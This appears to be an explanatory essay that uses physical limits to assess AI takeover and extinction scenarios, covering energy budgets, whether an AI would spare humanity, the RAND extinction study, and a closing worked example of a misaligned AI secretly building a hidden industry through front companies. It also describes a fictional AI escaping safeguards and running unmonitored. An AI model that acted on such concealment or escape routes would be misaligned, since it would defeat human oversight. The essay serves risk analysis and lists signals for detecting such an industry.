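Yudkowsky's figure of 800 GW to keep everyone's body going covers only the energy in the food, and growing it takes far more. On the maize plot in the earlier comparison, each person's food required 40,000 watts of sunlight. If crops grew indoors under lamps that were 50 per cent efficient and gave off only the half of the spectrum that plants use, feeding everyone would take about 320 TW of electricity. Microbes that live on hydrogen could make food with much less electricity. If they turned 10 per cent of it into food, feeding everyone would take 8 TW, but nobody has yet fed a population this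 way.

People also need power for water, heating, transport and medicine. The table assumes 500 watts per person, a fifth of today's average. For the world's 16 million square kilometres of cropland, it counts the 640 TW that Binder's solar film could generate there, before storage and transmission losses.

| What people would keep | Power | Share of a 20 TW industry | Share of a 1,000 TW industry | Share of the Sun's output |
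|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy in their food | 0.8 TW | 4% | 0.08% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| A frugal power supply | 4 TW | 20% | 0.4% | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Food grown under lamps | 320 TW | 16 times the total | 32% | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Present cropland | 640 TW | 32 times the total | 64% | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| All the Earth's sunlight | 174,000 TW | 8,700 times the total | 174 times the total | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The cropland row is an upper limit on what the industry would lose by sparing farms, because it could put its panels elsewhere. At 20 TW it would need half a million square kilometres, which would fit easily in the Sahara. At 1,000 TW it would need 25 million, about a sixth of all land, and could still avoid farms if it accepted poorer or more distant sites. Giving up farmland would be a real sacrifice only at several thousand terawatts, when the other land ran out.

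For an industry that used the whole Sun, even the last row is negligible. But no AI could start with the whole Sun.

### Why the Earth would matter most at first

The Earth already has mines, factories and power stations, and machines can use its materials without launching anything into space. The Earth would therefore be most useful to an AI while the AI's industry was small, when people's needs would also take the largest share of the available resources.

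Heat could make leaving people alive a bigger sacrifice for an AI than the table suggests. Freitas's cautious limit for the planet was 1,000 TW, but machines might be able to keep expanding to about 20,000 TW. An AI that kept the Earth habitable would have to give up 95 per cent of that industry or build it in space. Growing from 1,000 to 20,000 TW takes 4.3 doublings. If industry doubled every year on Earth but every two years in space, sparing people would delay the AI by about 4.3 years. If the doubling times were 16 and 32 days, the delay would be about ten weeks.

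Two AI safety researchers expect a shorter delay. Paul Christiano, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, guesses it would be closer to a month than a year. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, puts the delay at probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. Neither gives a calculation for his estimate. A month is plausible if industry doubles in days or weeks, but not if it takes a year to double on Earth and longer in space.

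For a patient AI, the difference hardly matters. Because the universe is expanding, a spacecraft that leaves today can never reach galaxies more than about 16.5 billion light-years away, even at nearly the speed of light. Each year of waiting brings that limit about one light-year closer. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of reachable space lost each year is about

3 ÷ (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

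A month's delay would reduce an AI's long-run resources by one part in 66 billion, and even a delay of 4.3 years would reduce them by slightly less than one part in a billion. This agrees with Greenblatt's estimate that preserving the Earth would reduce them by less than a billionth.

An AI could avoid much of the delay by moving people into shelters and letting the rest of the planet overheat. Growing everyone's food under lamps would take 1.6 per cent of the power of a 20,000 TW industry. Preventing extinction by keeping only 10,000 people alive would take roughly a millionth as much. Greenblatt thinks digital copies of people's minds might take only a trillionth of an AI's resources, though many people wouldn't regard being copied as surviving.

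### Whether an AI would pay

Christiano argues that an AI would gain so little from killing people that even a tiny preference about them would matter more than the resources. He puts the gain at between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources the AI could have. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting wildlife or honouring gods they don't believe in. He sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would care less than this about the civilisation that built it. By the same reasoning, a slight wish to be rid of people would also outweigh the resources at stake.

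Redwood Research lists three cases in which an AI's slight concern for people would not be enough to keep them alive. In the first, the AI is impatient. If it valued resources 1 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce their value to it by nearly a thousandth, millions of times the loss to a patient AI. In the second, AIs race each other and can't agree to slow down. If industry doubled every year, a rival with a month's lead would be 6 per cent larger, but if it doubled every 16 days, the rival would be nearly four times as large. In the third, the AI never acts on its concern, just as people and organisations often neglect things that would take little effort but that they care about only slightly.

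An AI might also spare people in the hope of a reward. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* defends this idea and traces it to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson. People who had kept control of their own AI, perhaps on another world, could simulate AIs that believed they had taken over, and reward those that spared their simulated humans. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have to weigh the possible reward against the resources it would give up by sparing people. If sparing people took a billionth of its resources and it saw a one-in-a-thousand chance that it was being tested, a reward of more than about a millionth of its resources would be enough.

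The arithmetic is correct, but the argument also requires an AI that takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation, and simulators who want to reward it for leaving people alive. Soares doubts that there would be enough such simulators, because others could reward an AI for something quite different.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that people might persuade a misaligned AI to cooperate by paying it about 10 cents a day, if it strongly disliked risk. This would work only while a rebellion had a significant chance of failing, because an AI that had safely taken control could refuse the money without risk.

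Soares's main answer to Christiano is that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as making it fully share human values. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why he and Yudkowsky expect a small amount of caring to go wrong. An AI's preferences would affect one another, so an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might first edit people to suit its other preferences, much as a conservationist might remove parasites from nature. It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish to destroy humanity. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals.

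These examples show that an AI's slight concern for people would not guarantee them a good life. They are less convincing evidence that everyone would die, since people survive in some form in several of them. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation instead of keeping the original humans.

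His other argument is that people could build a second superintelligence, so killing them would remove a possible rival. This risk is separate from the land and energy people use, but it also seems small for an AI that already controls the planet. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, replies that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person. At the earlier estimate of 100 watts per AI worker, two guards per person would use 1.6 TW, about 0.2 per cent of a 1,000 TW industry, plus the power for any robots. The argument is stronger before an AI has secured control, when killing people might help it win. Christiano considers fighting between AIs the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover.

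Physics can help estimate how much an AI would give up by leaving people alive, but it can't settle the rest of this dispute, which depends on the AI's goals. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that AIs that had seized power would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. A reader who accepted his basic argument put the chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. After allowing for deaths during the takeover and other causes, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would have a 25 per cent chance of causing extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. He calls these low-effort notes, and nobody has data that could test the numbers.

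### Whether people could trade for what they need

Some economists' arguments for why an AI might leave people alive don't depend on it caring about them. The principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo made famous in 1817, shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

Yudkowsky illustrates comparative advantage with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

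Sylvania gains from trade with Freedonia because it gives up fewer buns for each hot dog it makes. In the same way, people might do the jobs for which AI has the smallest advantage. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes an optimistic argument that a limit on chips would keep every AI busy with more valuable work, leaving well-paid jobs for people. The essay objects that much human work would also be worse than AI's, and that nobody wants a human surgeon when a better machine is available.

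A bigger gap in the argument is that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee wages high enough to buy food. *AGI will not make labor worthless* expects people to prosper by specialising, but accepts that this isn't mathematically certain and that people with work may still not have enough to eat. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the number of horses fell despite comparative advantage, because many could no longer earn the cost of their hay.

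People could be priced out of land. The 200-square-metre plot that feeds one person grows about 200 kilograms of maize a year, worth perhaps $40. Solar panels on the same plot would average 4,000 watts, and the electricity would be worth about $2,800 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, before the cost of the panels. Solar power hasn't pushed out farming because the world needs only a small area of panels. An industry that could use unlimited electricity would keep buying land, and people would have to outbid it for the land that grows their food. Hundreds of millions of people now live on less than $1,400 a year, half the value of that electricity.

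The same panels could run 40 AI workers, so someone who lived by selling their labour would be bidding one wage against the output of 40 workers, minus the cost of the AI workers' hardware. That hardware now costs over ten times as much as the electricity, so chips would limit the industry long before land did. The optimistic argument is therefore most convincing in the early years and would weaken as chips became plentiful and land became scarce.

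Trade also depends on the stronger side being unable to take what it wants. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives the example of a person who makes 100 cat videos a day and an AI that could make 500 with the energy the person uses for one. With all the person's energy, the AI could make 50,000 videos a day, so even a one-in-50,000 chance of seizing it would be worth one video on average. This assumes that a failed attempt carries no penalty, but laws and police are meant to impose one. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that an AI able to force people to work would not need to pay them.

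People who owned land, power stations or shares in AI companies could live on rent and dividends even if their labour were worth almost nothing. Supplying everyone with a frugal 500 watts would take only 0.4 per cent of the power of a 1,000 TW industry, so a small tax on that industry could pay for it. Such payments would protect people while courts and governments still worked, but an AI that had taken control of those institutions could stop paying.

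## How whole catastrophe scenarios are checked for physical feasibility

Checking a complete scenario means asking whether every step can physically happen in the time available, which is different from asking how likely the scenario is. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe as high as 99.99 per cent, and says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance at 10 to 20 per cent, calls such figures a wild guess. A physical check can't determine the odds either, but it can show that a step is impossible or how much it would require.

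### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In May 2025, the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines only whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed. RAND (2024) had already assessed the risks from AI, asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes for the US government.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes the method used in a project he proposed. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, starting from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they then tried to disprove it. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, according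 to *Extinction of the human species*.

The table's verdicts come from the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Scenario | Physical quantities | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads would make less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and could not irradiate all farmland | No plausible way to cause extinction |
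| Engineered pandemic | A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave over 800,000, and a few thousand could be enough for a recovery | Not possible to rule out |
| Deliberate warming | A few hundred million tonnes of very strong greenhouse gases would leave nowhere habitable | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

Ordinary climate change didn't qualify, because people could move towards the poles. The gases in the third scenario trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Little gas would be needed, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, because the Sun would supply the extra heat. By contrast, machines that warmed the Earth by 12 °C with their own waste heat would have to release about 8,000 TW, or 400 times the world's present energy use.

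The same quantity could make the plan hard to keep secret. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of a banned industrial gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. RAND's scenario needs over 10,000 times as much gas, so even a stockpile that leaked one part in 10,000 each year could be detected. Detection might take years, though, since the emissions reported in 2018 had been rising for about five years.

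RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction in any of these ways:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people

Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the strongest greenhouse gases, improving disease surveillance and funding AI safety research.

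The first requirement applies only to deliberate killing. RAND found that none of its three scenarios could happen by accident, but none of the three involved an industry that overheats the planet. Such an industry would kill people as a side effect, without extinction being the goal, and survivors in remote places wouldn't have to be tracked down because the heat would reach them too.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, makes a different objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that RAND had no reason to assume a future AI would use only three methods, and that taking control of people requires far less than killing them all. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means, over any length of time.

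The point about control is sound, but the example makes control look too easy. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and an AI would need something that could do an army's work. The occupation also left most of the population alive, so control makes extinction possible but not certain. As a commenter pointed out, the reply also addresses a different question from RAND's, since RAND had deliberately studied only methods that could kill everyone.

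### Predicting the outcome but not the route

In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most likely outcome of rushing to build smarter-than-human AI is that it consumes the Earth for resources. They think they can predict this without knowing what method the AI would use, much as someone can predict that a chess program will beat them without predicting its moves. In the book, they compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The officers couldn't have listed the weapons that would defeat them, but that wouldn't have kept them safe.

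This is a good answer to the argument that no route exists because nobody has described one. But the chess prediction also depends on both players starting with the same pieces. A strong player given enough extra pieces can beat the best program. A new AI would start with far fewer physical resources than humanity, so predicting that it would win requires an argument that its intelligence would make up the difference soon enough.

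In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot published the argument behind what is now called the Carnot limit on the efficiency of heat engines. A cavalry officer who had read it could not have foreseen tanks or jet aircraft, but he could have known that their engines would obey this limit, and no engine built since has exceeded it. Limits on energy and heat can therefore constrain a plan that nobody has thought of yet.

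Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have no theory that evidence could refute. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. They ask for predictions about earlier systems, not proof from a superintelligence that doesn't exist, because a theory that makes no such predictions can't be tested until it is too late to matter. They write that a colleague who brings cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

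Their demand is reasonable for claims about what AI systems want, which is mainly what they discuss. Earlier systems can provide some evidence about this. Axios reports recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own, although experts generally agree that current chatbots aren't plotting to end the world. The cookie example is less convincing, because people have long experience with colleagues but no experience with machines more capable than themselves. If an optimistic theory and a pessimistic one predict the same behaviour from weak systems, testing them can't show which theory is right.

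*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book for the website Lawfare, looks more closely at the steps leading to catastrophe. In the book, a fictional AI called Sable gets past its safeguards, steals a copy of itself, runs it unmonitored, gains access to laboratories, starts a pandemic, makes itself superintelligent, invents microscopic factories, covers the Earth with power plants and launches space probes. Kraus points out that better security at AI companies and laboratories could stop several of these steps, and that cheap AI monitors could watch for signs of scheming. He also argues that intelligence isn't the same as power, so he doubts that an AI could invent such factories quickly.

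Yudkowsky and Soares reach a different conclusion from their critics because they count the alternative ways an AI could do each step, while critics tend to count the steps themselves. If each of Sable's nine steps had an 80 per cent chance of working, the chance that all nine worked would be 0.8⁹, or 13 per cent. If the AI had two independent ways to do each step, each with an 80 per cent chance of working, its chance of completing any one step would rise to 96 per cent, and its chance of completing all nine would rise to 69 per cent.

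The percentages are invented, but assuming that the alternatives are independent is a weakness, because having more of them helps much less if they all need the same advanced chips or repair crews. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to save time by using simulations, designing around uncertainty and building faster laboratories first. Those methods could shorten research a lot, but the AI would still have to wait for concrete to set and furnaces to heat up. Critics can test such requirements, and pessimists can show that they could be met, without knowing the exact route the AI would take.

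### Whether brains are close to the limit

Some physical arguments are only loosely connected to the danger they are meant to rule out. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, argued that the human brain is close to the practical limits of computing. Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain is about a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. Cannell reasoned that if Yudkowsky was right, hardware could improve about a millionfold after matching the brain, perhaps very quickly if AI did the designing, but if the brain was already near the limit, hardware that matched it would have little room left to improve.

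Cannell accepted the Landauer limit as the minimum energy for erasing a bit, but argued that erasing one reliably takes about 50 times as much. He treated a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long, each losing energy as it passes a bit to the next, for a total of 10 to 100 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) per bit per millimetre. He also assumed that the stronger connections between brain cells work like analogue multipliers, each using about 100,000 charged particles per operation. He estimated that a brain would need up to about 2 watts for all this, and took its actual use to be about 10 watts.

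*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that these energy requirements come from particular designs. A machine can recover most of the energy that represents a bit when the bit is erased. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally could take as little as 0.32 electronvolts, compared with roughly 6,000 for Cannell's analogue method. Moving a bit doesn't erase it, and a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

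A cash prize for the best technical arguments produced a more concrete counterexample. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* credits Ege Erdil, one of the founders of Mechanize, with the idea of testing the claim on a real cable. Another entrant did the calculation for 100 metres of stiff coaxial cable carrying a 1-watt signal. The cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and could in theory carry 160 billion bits a second, so the loss is

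0.906 W ÷ (1.6 × 10¹¹ bits per second × 100,000 mm) ≈ 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

That is less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. The wires in chips do lose about as much energy as he said, but engineering constraints cause the loss. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it. Cannell replied in the comments on the rebuttal that he had meant conventional computers, which lose the energy of every bit they erase. He agreed that he should say so more carefully.

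With that qualification, his estimate for chips is less unusual. He thought the graphics chips of 2021 were 10 to 100 times less efficient than such chips could be, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 200-fold for current technology.

However, the danger doesn't depend much on who is right, because a less efficient machine can use more power, and data centres have no size limit comparable to the one the skull puts on the brain. A computer that needed 1,000 times the brain's 20 watts to do the same work would draw 20 kilowatts, and its electricity would cost $1.60 an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 1 GW data centre could run 50,000 such computers.

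Energy would still limit the total, since all the electricity the world now generates would run only about 160 million such machines. Cannell's argument is also useful against the scenario he disputes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, in which an AI rapidly improves itself on hardware it already has, invents nanotechnology and kills everyone within days or hours. If the hardware has little room for improvement, nearly all the gains have to come from better software. But one of his critics wrote that "It only takes one loophole," and an AI could avoid the problem by taking a few years and buying more chips.

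### Five common errors

Cannell mistook an engineering problem with wires for a physical limit. People on both sides of the debate about AI and resources make similar mistakes.

- People take inefficient for impossible. The human batteries in *The Matrix* would waste nearly all of the energy in their food, but they would produce some electricity.
- They take one failed route for all routes. Even if ecophagy turned out to be beyond any machine, an AI could still expand by building ordinary factories.
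- They extend exponential growth without limit. Factories made 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and production was doubling every six months. If that continued, they would make 17 billion in 2035, and at 60 kilograms each these would weigh more than half as much as all the steel the world now makes in a year.
- They take a bound for a forecast. Binder's 16-day doubling time is the shortest his solar design allows before supply-chain delays, and it doesn't predict that anyone will build the system.
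- They take today's engineering for a law of nature. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* supported its doubts in 2025 by noting that new language models had stopped improving exponentially, and that one of them made up answers 37 per cent of the time. These were problems with the products of that year, and AI systems have since proved theorems that had been open for decades.

### A hidden industry, check by check

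In this example, a misaligned AI secretly builds its own power supply and factories. It controls some money and a few companies run by people who don't know whom they work for. It begins with a desert solar site that produces 100 MW on average, and it plans to expand until it no longer needs anyone.

It could easily meet its initial needs for power and materials. The site's panels would have a peak output of about 500 MW, less than a thousandth of the solar capacity the world installs in a year.

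The site's silicon panels would also generate roughly 12 times the energy used to make them, because they would recover that energy in 1.6 years and last about 20 years.

Suitable materials would be harder to find in one place. Desert rock contains plenty of silicon, iron and aluminium, but a single site is unlikely to have good ores of copper, tin and everything else that machines need. The scenario therefore passes this check only if the AI can buy the missing materials or mine them elsewhere.

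Whether the plan would be too slow depends on the deadline. With solar power and realistic construction delays, Binder's figures imply a doubling time of about 20 months for an industry that has everything it needs. A small new industry would probably grow more slowly. The table uses a 20-month doubling time throughout, with solar panels that weigh 11 kilograms per square metre and cover half the ground.

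| Average power | Land | Weight of panels | Time from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 5 km² | 28,000 tonnes | 0 |
| 1 GW | 50 km² | 280,000 tonnes | 5.5 years |
| 1 TW | 50,000 km² | 280 million tonnes | 22 years |
| 20 TW | 1 million km² | 5.5 billion tonnes | 29 years |

With known technology, an AI therefore couldn't secretly overtake human industry within months, although the achievable growth rate doesn't rule out a version that takes three decades. If Binder's solar film worked and the rest of the industry kept up, the site's power would double every 16 days, growing from 100 MW to 20 TW in about nine months.

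The plan fails in 2026 because AI systems still depend on people. The site could run for years on stockpiled chips, but it couldn't grow without people to make new ones.

Heat wouldn't stop the AI's expansion until its power use reached thousands of terawatts, and it wouldn't have to take land or food from people before then. At 1 TW, its solar panels would cover about 0.03% of the Earth's land, and there is enough desert for many times that area. Harming people while it still needed human suppliers would also draw attention to it. It might attack people to avoid being shut down, but not because it was short of resources.

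The remaining difficulty is secrecy, and here the physics implies several signs that people could look for.

Land use is the easiest to see, because public satellites photograph nearly all land every few days in enough detail to show a solar farm of 5 square kilometres. A 1 TW solar farm would be as large as Slovakia. But a farm of 5 square kilometres would look like thousands of others, and a photograph doesn't show who controls a farm or why.

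Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, which is difficult to hide. If the 100 MW went into computers in a two-hectare building, the building would shed 5,000 watts per square metre, 25 times the average sunlight on the desert around it, and a thermal camera on a satellite could detect it. Burying the computers would only delay detection. In one year, 100 MW would warm a cube of rock 300 metres on a side by about 50 °C, and 1 TW would do the same to nearly 300 cubic kilometres. The Earth's overall heat balance would be a poor way to detect the heat, since an extra watt per square metre over the whole planet is 510 TW. Observers would have to look for individual hot sites, which would resemble ordinary data centres.

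Purchases, especially of chips, would reveal the most, because few companies make chips. At a kilowatt per processor, a 1 GW site would need a million processors, or about 4 per cent of analysts' estimate of the maximum annual supply. A 1 TW site would need solar panels with a peak output of 5 TW, more than the world now installs in eight years. The AI could make the chips and panels itself to leave fewer records with suppliers, but it would then need mines, smelters and chip plants, which take more land and give off more heat.

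The AI could therefore hide a small industry by making it look like a normal business, but not one large enough to rival the world's. An essay in Noema argues that physical limits like these make extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and provide natural checkpoints at which researchers can reduce the risk. The checkpoints are more useful when the industry grows slowly. Growing from 1 GW to 1 TW takes ten doublings, which is nearly 17 years if each takes 20 months but only about five months if each takes 16 days. Inspectors who visited every large site once a year would have about 16 chances to notice the slower expansion but might miss the faster one.
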